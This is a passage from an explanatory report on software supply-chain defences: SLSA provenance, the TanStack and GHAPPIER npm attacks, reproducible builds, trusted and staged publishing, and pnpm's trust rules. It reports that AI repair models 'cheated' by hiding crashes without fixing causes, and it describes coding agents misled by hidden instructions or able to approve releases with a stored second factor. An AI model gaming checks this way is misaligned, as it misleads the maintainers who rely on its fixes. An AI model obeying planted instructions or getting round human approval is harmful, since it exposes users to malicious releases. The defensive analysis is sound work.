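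Some systems also compare behaviour. *SoK* (2025), a survey of repair methods, lists two that validate patches with differential fuzzing. Meta's AutoPatchBench (2025), a benchmark for AI-written security fixes, uses fuzzing and differential testing. In a passage quoted by Hasnain (2025), Meta reports that models sometimes "cheated" by removing or changing code so that the crash disappeared but its cause remained. They did so more often when asked to try again in the same session, and the verification step caught most of these patches.

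A project facing a new vulnerability doesn't have a developer-written fix to compare a patch against, as a benchmark can, but it can compare the patched version with the old one. It can rerun this comparison, the attack and the earlier tests in its own CI workflow, without relying on the results the repair system reports.

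## Build provenance and the SLSA levels

Kim can review, test and approve the upload patch, but the website's developers install a package, and someone could have put different code in that package. SLSA cites two attacks that used this gap. In the event-stream attack, an attacker who controlled a small dependency published a malicious version without changing the public source. In the other, an attacker published a version of the browser extension The Great Suspender that was not built from its supposed source. Build provenance lets a registry or user reject such a package because its signed build record is missing or wrong.

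### What a provenance attestation contains

Suppose that a CI workflow on GitHub builds version 2.4.1 of the upload library, which includes Dana's patch. In the format that SLSA recommends, a shortened attestation might contain:

```
subject:               upload-library-2.4.1.tar.gz
                       sha256: <hash of the package>
predicateType:         SLSA provenance, version 1
buildType:             GitHub Actions workflow
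externalParameters:
  repository:          <address of the library's repository>
  ref:                 refs/heads/main
  workflow:            release.yml
resolvedDependencies:
  gitCommit:           <hash of the merged commit>
builder.id:            <GitHub's hosted build machines>
invocationId:          <address of this workflow run>
startedOn:             2026-12-01T12:00:00Z
```

The `subject` identifies the package by its hash, so nobody can reuse the attestation for another file. The `predicateType` gives the record's format, and the `buildType` specifies how to interpret the parameters below it.

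The `externalParameters` field records what someone outside the platform chose, here the repository, branch and workflow. SLSA treats these values as untrusted because an attacker can start a build with different ones. The main branch changes with every merge, so `resolvedDependencies` records the exact commit. It can also list other files the build fetched, but SLSA does not require a complete list at any level.

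The `builder.id` stands for the whole build platform, including the people who run it. The `invocationId` identifies one run, which helps an investigator find its logs.

A signature, which on GitHub usually comes from Sigstore, covers the entire record.

### What the verifier checks

A verifier first needs a list of the builders it trusts, with their keys or Sigstore identities and the highest SLSA level it trusts each one to meet. SLSA's *Build* then recommends roughly these checks:

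1. Check the signature against the trusted builders.
2. Compare the hash in `subject` with the hash of the downloaded package.
3. Confirm that the record is SLSA provenance.
4. Look up the signer and the `builder.id` together to find the level.
5. Confirm that this is the builder expected for this package.
6. Confirm that the source repository is the expected one.
7. Compare the build type and the other parameters with the expected values, and reject any parameter that the verifier does not recognise.

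The fourth check uses both values so that one company cannot vouch for another's builds. For example, GitHub may sign for its own builder but not for Google's.

Checking the `ref` matters even when the repository is correct. If the coding agent pushed an unapproved commit to a side branch and a workflow built it, the attestation would still have a valid signature and identify the correct repository. Only the `ref` would show that the code did not come from the main branch.

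The verifier also needs expected values for a package's repository and builder. It can take them from the first version and raise an alert when a later version differs, but this fails if the first version was malicious. The publisher can instead declare them, in which case a single stolen account should not be enough to change them. The programming language Go avoids most of this problem by using the repository's address as the package's name.

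These checks cover one package and not its dependencies. The upload library could meet the highest level while relying on a package with no provenance. This limit is deliberate, because otherwise no project could reach a level until all its dependencies had.

### Build levels 1 to 3

SLSA grades builds by how hard it is to forge the provenance or tamper with the build. Level 0 means a package meets none of the requirements.

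| Level | What it requires | What it stops | Whom users must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists, possibly without a signature | Mistakes, such as a release built from a commit missing from the official repository | Everyone who can replace the package or its record |
| 2 | A hosted platform runs the build, then generates and signs the provenance | Someone who changes or replaces the package after the build | The platform, and every developer who can influence the build |
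| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing keys away from them | Someone who tampers with a build from another build, or forges its provenance from inside | The platform and its administrators |

Level 2 already helps against a thief with a stolen upload token, provided somebody checks the provenance. The thief can publish a package but cannot easily get the build platform to sign a record linking it to the official repository. The same check also exposes an impostor package with a similar name, because its publisher cannot show that the package came from the real project.

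Level 3 does not protect users from a malicious administrator of the build platform, who could change both the package and its provenance record. It also does not make the project's build instructions safe, because a maintainer can still write a workflow that downloads and runs a program from an unreliable website.

### Why builds need isolation

A build runs code that the platform's operators did not write, including the project's scripts, its compilers and sometimes its dependencies. SLSA therefore separates the build environment, where this code runs, from the platform's control plane, which starts builds and writes the provenance.

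If code in the build environment could reach the signing key, it could sign a record that named any repository and commit. At level 3, the control plane must generate or verify the record's fields itself. SLSA lets the build report the hash of its own output, which is a reasonable exception because a build that could report another file's hash could also have produced that file.

Level 3 requires that every build run in a fresh environment and that builds running at the same time cannot affect each other. Otherwise, even if the signing key is protected, one build could change the files that another uses, and the control plane could correctly record the source commit for a package that also contains an attacker's code.

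A build cache keeps downloaded or partly built files so that the next build runs faster. If a build that tests a stranger's pull request can write to the same cache as a release build, the stranger can leave altered files for the release build to use. Under level 3, a build must produce the same output whether or not it uses the cache.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a group of widely used JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. The malware stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and SSH keys, according to OSV's *Malware in @tanstack/\* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026).

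The attacker did not need to steal a maintainer's password or get any code approved. SLSA describes how the attack worked:

1. The attacker opened a pull request from a copy of the project. One of TanStack's workflows automatically ran the attacker's code with access that only trusted code should have had.
2. The code placed altered files in a cache that the project's workflows shared.
3. TanStack's real release workflow later loaded those files, which brought the attacker's code into the release build.
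4. That code took the workflow's OIDC token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish packages directly to npm.

The malware went on to infect more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. The attack also reached Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, through TanStack on 11 May. The security firm Mandiant later found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with the production code Grafana delivers to its users. InfoQ (2026) reports that TanStack learned of the compromise from outside researchers because its own systems had raised no alert.

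All the malicious packages had cryptographically valid provenance. It contained the correct repository, release workflow, branch and builder because the code had run inside TanStack's release workflow. A user who ran all seven checks could therefore have accepted the packages.

### Whether this was a level 3 failure

Several reports described the packages as having "valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations", which would mean that an attacker had defeated SLSA's highest build level. SLSA replied that the signatures were valid but the platform met only level 2. One build had poisoned another's cache, the attacker's code had carried over into a later build, and the release build could reach the signing identity, all of which level 3 forbids.

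The SLSA reply is correct that the platform did not meet level 3, because anyone assessing the platform could have found before the attack that it broke the rule. The weakness was part of GitHub's normal design. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that the service had let every kind of workflow write to the cache, including workflows that strangers could trigger. Without this evidence, the reply could look like an excuse, since it could be given after any successful attack.

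The mistake is easy to make because an attestation has no field for its level. The verifier assigns the level from its own list of trusted builders. A verifier that had wrongly listed GitHub's ordinary builder at level 3 would have accepted the malicious packages at level 3 too.

Cache isolation was the most important missing guarantee, because separate caches would have kept the attacker's code from reaching the release build by this route. Protecting only the token would have prevented the direct upload, but the code would still have been inside the release build and could have tried to alter the packages before the platform signed them.

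In June 2026, GitHub closed this route by making the main branch's cache read-only for workflows that outsiders can trigger. The change also covers workflows started by issue comments, which are one way to start an AI bot. A bot misled by a stranger's comment can no longer leave files in that cache for a release build. However, workflows started by a code push can still write to it, so one trusted build can affect another, which level 3 does not allow.

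GitHub also changed its standard component for fetching code to block outsiders' code by default in the workflows that attackers most often exploit. TanStack removed the risky trigger and turned off its caches, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*.

Projects on GitHub can reach level 3 by building through a shared workflow that their own developers do not control. The projects' users then have to trust whoever maintains the shared workflow, and an attacker who took over that workflow could affect every project that uses it.

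### What the failed runs would have shown

Both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed. TanStack's tests had detected a problem, but the attacker's code had already used the token to publish. Standard SLSA tools do not check whether a run succeeded. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published during failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes.

The alert would probably have come too late to stop the uploads, which took six minutes, but it would have let TanStack warn users and have the packages removed sooner. A project could set up such an alert by using the `invocationId` in each new attestation to find the run and check its result.

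A more careful attacker could let the tests pass. Some legitimate releases would also set off the alert, for instance if the package was published correctly but a later step that posts an announcement failed. A project should therefore have someone investigate these alerts promptly, but not treat every failed run as proof of an attack.

### Reproducible builds

Another way to check a package is to rebuild it elsewhere. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) gives the standard definition: a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy.

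Many builds fail this test for harmless reasons. If a build writes the current time into the package, two builds a second apart have different hashes. Developers can prevent this by having their tools use a fixed time, such as the time of the source commit. Some builds also include the name of the folder where they ran, which can change the hash too.

Debian, a Linux distribution, builds its packages on its own machines and saves a description of the environment for each build. An independent rebuilder uses that description to recreate the environment, builds the package from source and compares the result with the file that Debian distributes. Levsen reported these results in May 2026:

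| Debian version | Packages for any processor | Packages for standard PC processors (amd64) |
|---|---|---|
| Forky, in development | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Trixie, released in 2025 | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| Security updates for Trixie | 82.9% | 82.7% |

The security updates are a small group, with 17 and 15 failing source packages. Even so, the lower rate is unfortunate, because users install these updates quickly, with little time to check for tampering.

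Debian now also enforces reproducibility. *Bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026) announced that Debian's next release would exclude new packages that nobody could reproduce and existing packages that stop being reproducible. Levsen notes that the release team can grant exceptions and that older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now.

A rebuilder could have detected altered TanStack packages, because it would have built them without TanStack's poisoned cache and produced different output. But rebuilders help only if they are independent. SLSA warns that if they all run the same software, an attacker could exploit one flaw in it to compromise them all. Levsen counts five or six rebuilders for Debian and asks more people to run them, so that users do not have to rely on Levsen's.

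### Rebuilding packages from npm and PyPI

Rebuilding is harder on registries such as npm and PyPI, where maintainers build packages wherever they like and the registry often has no record of how. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, tried to rebuild 34,005 packages automatically from public information. Their program searched for the right commit, worked out which tools to install, ran the standard build commands and compared the result with the published package. It allowed differences in details such as file dates, and in a fixed list of files and fields that do not affect how the package runs.

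The table shows the share of sampled packages that the program successfully rebuilt and matched, calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Registry | Packages without provenance | Packages with provenance | Gain from using the provenance itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io (Rust) | 65% | 84% | 0.8 points |
| npm (JavaScript) | 27% | 53% | 1.5 points |
| PyPI (Python) | 32% | 75% | 3.6 points |
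| RubyGems (Ruby) | 56% | 72% | −0.9 points |

Packages with provenance did much better, but the provenance explains little of this. When the program ignored it and searched for the commit by other means, it matched almost as many of them. Projects that publish provenance apparently tend to have more orderly builds anyway.

A more thorough rebuilder might match more packages. But the sample excluded the 15% to 42% of packages, depending on the registry, that did not link to a public repository, so the share that matches across a whole registry is probably lower.

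Solarin and colleagues examined 134 packages with provenance that did not match exactly, and found 185 causes. The most common, with 47 cases, was a different version of a build tool or dependency. In another 38, the release workflow had changed the source before building it, for instance by updating a version number. The attestation records the commit that started the workflow, which is not always the final commit that went into the package, so a reviewer who opens the recorded commit may see slightly different code from what users install.

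In Debian, a package that does not reproduce is unusual enough to investigate. On npm, most packages without provenance fail to reproduce for ordinary reasons, so rejecting every mismatch would block a large part of the registry. A mismatch is much more suspicious when many earlier versions of the package matched.

Google runs a similar service, OSS Rebuild, which relies on build instructions prepared for particular packages. In a test of 600 popular packages, OSS Rebuild matched 26% and Solarin and colleagues' program matched 55%. But OSS Rebuild did better on the npm packages it already supported, matching 46% compared with the program's 39%, because someone had worked out the unusual steps those builds needed.

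### A perfect record of a flawed patch

The flawed upload library would still have valid provenance, because the patch removed the path check from the source before the build. A level 3 platform could build the merged commit and sign the record, independent rebuilders could produce the same package, and every check by the website's developers could pass.

If Dana's patch had kept the check and an attacker had removed it during the build, a clean rebuild would contain the check and the published package would not, so their hashes would differ. The vulnerability would be the same whether the patch or the attacker removed the check, but rebuilding can detect only a removal made after review.

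Provenance becomes more useful once somebody discovers the flaw. The website's developers can use their installed package's hash to find its attestation and source commit, then check whether that commit includes Dana's patch. From the commit, an investigator can find the pull request, Kim's approval and perhaps the agent's session log. When the maintainers publish a repaired version, the developers can use its provenance to confirm that it was built from a commit that restores the check.

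## Trusted publishing to package registries

Many projects upload packages to a registry with a token stored on their CI platform. Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with the identity of a registered CI workflow. PyPI announced it in *Introducing Trusted Publishers* (April 2023). Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) describes it as just another way to log in, except that the two sides never have to share a secret beforehand.

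### The exchange

Suppose that the upload library's release workflow is in a file called `release.yml`. Following PyPI's description, a release would work like this:

1. On PyPI's website, Dana registers the repository's owner and name, the filename `release.yml` and, optionally, a GitHub environment, which is a named set of rules for sensitive jobs.
2. A maintainer starts a release, and the workflow asks GitHub for an OIDC token.
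3. GitHub issues a signed token that describes the running workflow.
4. The workflow sends the token to PyPI.
5. PyPI checks GitHub's signature and compares the token's claims with what Dana registered.
6. If they match, PyPI issues an upload token that works only for this project and expires after 15 minutes.
7. The workflow uploads the package.

Simplified, the OIDC token contains:

```
issuer:         GitHub Actions
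audience:       PyPI
repository:     <owner>/upload-library
repository_id:  <permanent number>
workflow:       release.yml
environment:    release
ref:            refs/heads/main
```

The token's audience claim identifies the service that should accept it, so nobody can use a token meant for Sigstore to log in to PyPI. GitHub fills in the repository and workflow claims from the run itself, so a run of `test.yml` can't get a token that lists its workflow as `release.yml`. But anyone who can rename files in the repository can rename `test.yml` to `release.yml`.

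### What remains to protect

A project that uses trusted publishing doesn't need a permanent upload token, which could leak. The Cline attacker published with a stolen npm token, which would not have worked if the package had accepted uploads only from a registered workflow. npm still accepts old tokens after a workflow is registered, and its *Trusted publishers* recommends turning on a setting that disallows them.

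npm's documentation also describes the short-lived tokens as impossible to extract, but the TanStack attacker took one from a build machine's memory and published with it. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* gives more realistic advice: maintainers should treat a registered workflow like an upload token, and let nobody start it whom they would not trust with the token.

By default, anyone who can push commits freely can edit `release.yml` to run whenever they like, and that can be a large group. A coding agent with the same access could do this too, including by following instructions hidden in a stranger's bug report. Pull requests from outsiders' forks normally cannot get an OIDC token. The exception is `pull_request_target`, a trigger that runs a workflow with the project's own access when an outsider opens a pull request.

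PyPI suggests requiring a person to approve each release job through a GitHub environment, and limiting who can create release tags. It also recommends building the package in a separate job, so that the project's scripts and dependencies never run where they could steal the OIDC token. When a maintainer leaves, the others should review the registered workflows, because these are tied to the project and remain after the person who added them is removed.

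### Four registries

npm, crates.io (for Rust) and RubyGems (for Ruby) use the same basic exchange. RubyGems' *Trusted publishing* describes an upload token that works only for the packages whose maintainers registered the workflow.

| Registry | How long the upload permission lasts | Notable difference |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 15 minutes | A maintainer can register a workflow before the package exists |
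| npm | Minutes | A maintainer can limit a workflow to submitting releases for approval |
| crates.io | 30 minutes | The first release had to be manual when the feature launched |
| RubyGems | A short time | The upload command has a separate option for attestations |

The rule about first releases comes from Rust Blog's *crates.io* (2025). Willison (2025) points out in *crates.io* that PyPI's "pending publisher" feature avoids this step. Larson explains in guidance for registries that Go does not need trusted publishing because its package index does not host separate packages, so there are no uploads to authenticate.

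### Permission to upload and provenance

Trusted publishing helps the registry decide whether to accept an upload. It does not show whether someone altered the package before or after the build, so users still need provenance.

npm makes the two easy to confuse because it adds provenance automatically when a workflow on GitHub or GitLab uses trusted publishing. This applies only to public packages from public repositories. npm adds none for CircleCI, another CI provider, and maintainers can turn it off. A release without provenance may therefore still have come from a registered workflow. A workflow can also upload with an ordinary token and request provenance separately.

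### Repository names that others could claim

*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) describes a way to publish someone else's package without stealing anything. Researchers at Bloom Security found that npm identified a registered repository by its name, such as `dana/upload-library`. GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the OIDC token, but npm did not check the number.

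If a maintainer renamed, transferred or deleted the repository, its old name could become available. An attacker could create a repository with that name, add a workflow with the right filename and get permission to publish. Bloom demonstrated the whole attack on its own package and counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. The count excludes packages protected by GitHub's block on reusing some popular repositories' names.

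The malicious release would also have valid provenance naming the attacker's repository. That repository has the name the maintainer registered, so a user who checked only the name would accept the package.

The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the attack worked only if nobody had yet published the package from the registered repository. The exposed packages were those whose maintainers had set up trusted publishing but never used it.

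Bloom reported the flaw in June 2026, and GitHub announced its fix on 2 October. A new registration now expires after 48 hours unless the workflow publishes successfully, and the first successful publication ties it to the repository's permanent ID. The fix removes the long-forgotten registrations that made the attack practical, but new registrations remain exposed for up to 48 hours. npm could probably prevent this too by looking up the repository's ID when the maintainer saves the registration, but it does not check the details at that point. Bloom did not know whether anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

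If someone deletes a GitLab account and another person creates one with the same name, PyPI accepts the new account's tokens. PyPI has protections against this kind of attack, but they do not cover GitLab.

### The GHAPPIER campaign

On 9 September 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`, a package that connects AI systems to outside tools. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports how the security firm CloudSEK reconstructed the attack:

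1. The attacker used a maintainer's account, which could already push to the main branch.
2. They changed three lines so that any push would start the release workflow.
3. Fourteen minutes later, they rewrote the workflow so that it could publish without anyone's help.
4. The first malicious release was broken, but the second worked. It was the package's latest version for nearly 36 minutes.

The release contained GHAPPIER, a program that downloads more malware and eventually gives the attacker remote control of the machine. The release's provenance was valid and correctly identified the attacker's commit. CloudSEK found no flaw in npm or GitHub and suspects that malware on a developer's computer gave the attacker access.

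npm trusted the right repository in this case, whereas in the repository-name attack it would have trusted the wrong one. But a single account could change both the code and the workflow that released it, and the release's provenance could not show whether a second person had approved the commit. CloudSEK recommends an alert for any change to a release workflow's triggers, which would have given the maintainers 14 minutes' warning here.

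Protecting the main branch is not always enough. In June 2026, attackers using a Red Hat maintainer's account published more than 30 packages from temporary branches without touching the main one, according to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*. npm's registration form has no field for the branch, so a project has to restrict which branches can publish through a GitHub environment. The malicious packages had valid provenance, as did ten malicious versions of another npm package that Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported in August.

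### Staged publishing

npm now has a way to stop a compromised workflow from releasing a package by itself. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced it in May. The workflow uploads the package to a queue, where users cannot install it, and a maintainer releases it by passing a two-factor check. The workflow's own token cannot approve the release. If the GHAPPIER attacker had faced this rule, push access would not have been enough.

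The rule works only if the project closes the other routes to publishing. Tokens and workflows with permission to publish directly can still do so while another version waits in the queue. A package can have up to ten registered workflows, and npm accepts an upload that matches any one of them, so one forgotten registration can let a release bypass the rule.

GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) describes safer settings for registrations created since September, which allow only staging unless the maintainer adds direct publishing. npm also disables the approval button until its malware scan finishes. Registrations that predate staged publishing still allow direct publishing.

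### What the maintainer sees before approving

npm's *Staged publishing* tells maintainers to check the package's name, version, release tag, publisher and hash. They can also download the package and inspect it.

The version number alone may expose an attack like GHAPPIER, because the maintainer would see a release that nobody had planned. It is little help if an attacker has slipped code into a planned release, as the TanStack attacker could have done with the poisoned cache. The hash is useful only to a maintainer who has independently rebuilt the package and can compare the hashes. Otherwise, the maintainer has to download the file and look for unexpected differences from the previous release.

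npm is also introducing batch approval, which lets a maintainer release up to 100 packages with one two-factor check. This suits projects that publish many packages together, but few people will inspect 100 files before pressing the button.

Staged publishing is also optional for maintainers. Adnan Khan, a security researcher quoted in InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available, Adding a Human Approval Step* (2026), urged everyone who publishes on npm to turn it on immediately. Others called it a band-aid or asked why npm did not make it compulsory.

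### Whether an agent could approve a release

npm intends the approver to be a person. npm's command reference describes the two-factor check as "proof-of-presence", meaning that a human takes part in the release. But the approval command also accepts a one-time code as an option. Many people get these codes from an app that computes them from a stored secret and the current time. An agent with that secret could compute the code and approve the release.

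Passkeys, which let people sign in with a private key stored on a device or in a password manager, make this harder when they require a touch or a fingerprint. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) recommends them for new two-factor set-ups. Even then, an agent that controls a maintainer's browser could fill in everything else and ask for the touch, and the maintainer might give it without reading the page.

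Giving an agent the second factor would defeat the purpose of staged publishing, because the project would again have a stored secret that can release a package, and an attacker who misled the agent could use it. The agent is better suited to preparing the decision, which it could do by downloading the staged package, comparing it with the last release and an independent build, and listing the unexplained differences. A maintainer would then decide whether to approve the release from a separate device that the agent cannot control.

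### GitHub's other new defaults

GitHub, which owns npm, changed several other defaults in June and July 2026. The table draws on GitHub's summary, GitHub (2026) on fetching outsiders' code, and GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026).

| New default | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| High-impact npm accounts become read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code | Takeovers that the owner does not notice within 72 hours |
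| GitHub's standard component refuses to fetch outsiders' code in the privileged workflows that attackers most often exploit | Workflows that fetch the code with other commands, or that start from an issue comment |
| npm 12 does not run packages' installation scripts unless the user allows them | Malware that runs when the program starts, as GHAPPIER did |
| npm 12 does not fetch dependencies from Git repositories or web addresses unless the user allows it | Malicious packages on the registry itself |
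| Dependabot waits three days before proposing an ordinary update | Attacks that nobody detects within three days |

On 16 July, GitHub updated older versions of the component to apply the rule on fetching code. Projects that had pinned an exact version did not get the change automatically, so in this case pinning delayed a security improvement.

In late July, npm stopped letting tokens that skip the two-factor check create other tokens, add maintainers or change registered workflows. These tokens can still publish directly, but GitHub plans to end this in January 2027, according to its *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026).

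GitHub also added optional rules on who can start workflows and which events can trigger them. GitHub (2026) lists Copilot among the accounts these rules can cover, so a project can let the agent contribute code but not run workflows. For public repositories without such a rule, GitHub created a default policy that blocks `pull_request_target`. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* gives 2 December 2026 as the enforcement date.

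### Waiting periods, workflow identity or authors' keys

These changes revived an argument about how best to protect a registry. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* reports the positions developers took on Hacker News.

Waiting before installing a new version works even against previously unseen malware. As one commenter argued, a delay gives scanners time to work and does not depend on detection rules keeping up with attackers' techniques. A three-day wait would have protected users from both the Cline release and GHAPPIER. It would not stop an attack that stays hidden for more than three days, and it delays useful updates, which is why Dependabot exempts security fixes.

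The 72-hour freeze on npm accounts is weaker because it relies on the owner noticing, and commenters pointed out that maintainers travel and take holidays. One commenter, lrvick, described a package used by about 70,000 companies whose only author had let their email domain expire. lrvick bought the domain for eight dollars, which made it possible to reset the author's password. An author who has let the domain expire is unlikely to see a warning sent there.

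Defenders of workflow identity argue that it leaves no permanent key to steal, and that an attacker must run a particular workflow, which leaves a trace on GitHub. With staged publishing, the attacker must also pass a separate two-factor check. GHAPPIER shows that without this check, anyone who controls the repository can also control the release.

lrvick would rather have authors sign packages with their own keys, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. An attacker who took over the author's email, registry account or workflow would still lack the key. npm has refused for a decade to add such signatures, even as an option, on the ground that they would deter contributors. Another commenter replied that Linux distributions are safer mainly because few people can publish and updates take time to reach users. A compromised build system would also sign malicious packages.

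That reply is right about keys stored on a build system, but an author can keep the key on a separate device. The author then has to check the package before signing it, as with staged publishing, or the signature will also cover anything an attacker added to the build. If CloudSEK is right about how the attacker got in, a key on an infected laptop would have been little help against GHAPPIER.

Staged publishing offers much of the protection of author signatures with less work, since the author already needs a second factor to log in. But only npm can check that factor, so users have to trust npm's decision to release the package. Users could check an author's signature themselves, even if an attacker had taken over the registry. npm therefore has a good reason to offer signatures as an option for widely used packages, whose maintainers are more likely to accept the extra work.

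## Checking the evidence when a package is installed

An attestation protects users only if someone checks it. PyPI checks each attestation when a maintainer uploads it, and PyPI (2024) announced an interface that lets installers check it again. But the standard behind these attestations doesn't define a check for installers to run. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that anyone whose installer doesn't check attestations still has to trust PyPI to serve them honestly.

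### What installers check by default

The table is based on npm's *Viewing package provenance*, pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks*, the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*, and Homebrew's security guide. Homebrew is an installer for macOS and Linux, pnpm is an alternative installer for npm packages, and uv is an alternative to pip, the standard Python installer.

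| Installer | On by default in 2026 | What users must switch on or run themselves |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | Blocks dependencies' installation scripts | A command that checks provenance; a delay before installing new releases |
| pnpm 12 | Blocks dependencies' installation scripts; waits a day before installing new releases | A rule against releases with weaker evidence than earlier ones |
| pip and uv | No attestation check | A separate program that checks attestations |
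| Homebrew | Checks hashes and signed package information | Attestation checks |

npm's command, `npm audit signatures`, works only on packages that are already installed. Because npm 12 blocks installation scripts by default, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains, a careful developer can now run the check before starting the program.

Python developers can record a package's expected publisher in a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of each dependency. Since neither pip nor uv compares that publisher with the attestation, the Python Developer Tooling Handbook recommends that reviewers look for a changed or missing publisher whenever a pull request updates the file.

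### pnpm's rule against weaker evidence

A thief who uploads a package with a stolen token skips the project's CI workflow, so the release may lack evidence that earlier releases had. Since November 2025, pnpm has had an optional setting, `trustPolicy: no-downgrade`, that looks for this drop. In pnpm 10, it ranks each release's evidence:

- 0: no evidence
- 1: provenance
- 2: a trusted publisher, meaning that a registered workflow uploaded the release.

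If *r*(*v*) is the rank of version *v*, pnpm blocks *v* when

*r*(*v*) < max *r*(*u*), over all versions *u* published before *v*.

For a stable version, the comparison leaves out test releases. It uses publication dates rather than version numbers, which matters when a project maintains several versions at once. semver, a package that compares version numbers and has about a billion downloads a week, shows what can go wrong:

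```
version   published    evidence      pnpm's decision
7.5.2     June 2023    provenance    allow
6.3.1     July 2023    none          block
```

Both releases fix the same vulnerability. Version 6.3.1 is a backport, a copy of the fix for people who still use the older 6.x line. A maintainer published it by hand, and pnpm refuses to install it, reporting a "possible package takeover".

### How often the rule blocks an install

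In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) measured how often this happens. In September 2026, he turned the rule on in pnpm 10.29.3 and had it work out the dependencies for the latest versions of 1,997 npm packages. These were the 1,000 most-downloaded packages and 997 chosen at random from those updated most recently.

The rule blocked 16 of the popular packages (1.6%) and 76 of the recently updated ones (7.6%). In most cases, the rule rejected one of the package's dependencies, so a single release could block many installs. semver 6.3.1 caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. All 16 packages were tools for building, checking or testing JavaScript.

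If a project accepts a range of versions of a dependency, newer releases of pnpm, such as 12.9.1, pick the newest version that passes the rule instead of blocking the install. With its default settings, pnpm 12.9.1 blocked 15 popular and 58 recently updated installs, and completed another 13 with an older version of a dependency. This is convenient, but if the blocked release is a security fix, the developer sees no error and gets a version that may still have the vulnerability.

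pnpm now also ranks staged publishing, where a maintainer approves the release with a second factor, above a trusted publisher. A package that stages one release must therefore stage every later one, or pnpm will block it.

### How many attacks the rule could catch

Registries delete malicious releases, so Santos-Grueiro could not test the rule on them directly. He instead reconstructed 12 attacks from advisories and the projects' own reports. The attacks, ten on npm and two on PyPI, all used stolen tokens or accounts and together included 41 malicious releases. He also examined every npm malware advisory in GitHub's database from April 2023 to September 2026 and found 1,654 attacked packages with an established history.

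Only 289 of those packages (17.5%) had provenance or a trusted publisher on any release before the attack. The rule had nothing to compare for the others. The percentage is uncertain because about half of the 289 came from two large campaigns. Accounting for how attacks cluster in campaigns gives a range of 6.5% to 43.9%.

In the reconstructed attacks, the rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases. But the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it with the access they already had:

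- For 13 releases, the package's earlier versions had only provenance. The attacker could have attached provenance from their own repository, because pnpm does not check which repository it names.
- The other two were releases of axios, a popular package for making web requests. The attacker had taken over the lead maintainer's npm account and could have registered a different trusted publisher.

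The other two flagged releases were on PyPI, which compares each attestation with the registered workflow. The rule is therefore useful mainly against attackers who do not know about it or do not bother to get around it.

The study does not cover attackers who control the project's own workflow, as in the TanStack and GHAPPIER attacks. In the advisories, Santos-Grueiro found 119 malicious versions that attackers had published through a project's own trusted publisher, and the rule flags none of them.

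### What evidence each registry offers

An installer can compare only what the registry publishes. Santos-Grueiro collected the records of 815 packages from five registries, including Maven Central, the main one for Java. The table shows the percentage of packages with each kind of evidence on at least one release.

| Registry | Publisher | Source repository | CI workflow | Provenance | Signing key | Keyless (Sigstore) signature |
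|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm | 100 | 86 | 42 | 43 | 100 | 43 |
| PyPI | 40 | 87 | 37 | 40 | none | 40 |
| Maven Central | 100 | 91 | none | none | 99 | none |
| crates.io | 100 | 94 | none | 13 | none | none |
| RubyGems | none | 63 | none | none | none | none |

Some of the high figures are weaker evidence than they seem. npm's signing key belongs to the registry, so a thief's upload is signed with the same key as a maintainer's. Maven Central's "publisher" is the project's registered name, not the person who uploaded the file. The 13% for crates.io refers to records of trusted publishing, which have no signed attestation. A separate search found keyless signatures on 5.9% of the RubyGems releases and 0.1% of the Maven ones.

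### Remembering who signed earlier releases

An installer could also record the identity that signed a package's earlier releases and raise an alert when it changes. This check, called an identity pin, could catch an attacker who attaches provenance from a different repository, which pnpm's rule accepts.

The difficulty is deciding how much of the identity to compare. A workflow's Sigstore certificate names the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag that started the run. If the upload library released each version from its own tag, its certificates would contain:

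```
2.4.1   <owner>/upload-library   release.yml   refs/tags/v2.4.1
2.4.2   <owner>/upload-library   release.yml   refs/tags/v2.4.2
```

A pin on the full identity would raise an alert at every release, although the same workflow signed them all. Santos-Grueiro tested four kinds of pin on 165 npm and PyPI packages that had at least two keyless-signed releases:

| What the pin compares | Packages that raise an alert |
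|---|---|
| Full identity | 75.8% |
| Full identity, but accepting any tag | 30.3% |
| Repository and workflow file | 13.9% |
| Repository only | 7.9% |

The attackers who published Red Hat's packages from temporary branches used the right repository, so a check that pinned only the repository and ignored branches would have accepted the packages. Santos-Grueiro suggests accepting any tag but still comparing branches for projects that release from maintenance branches.

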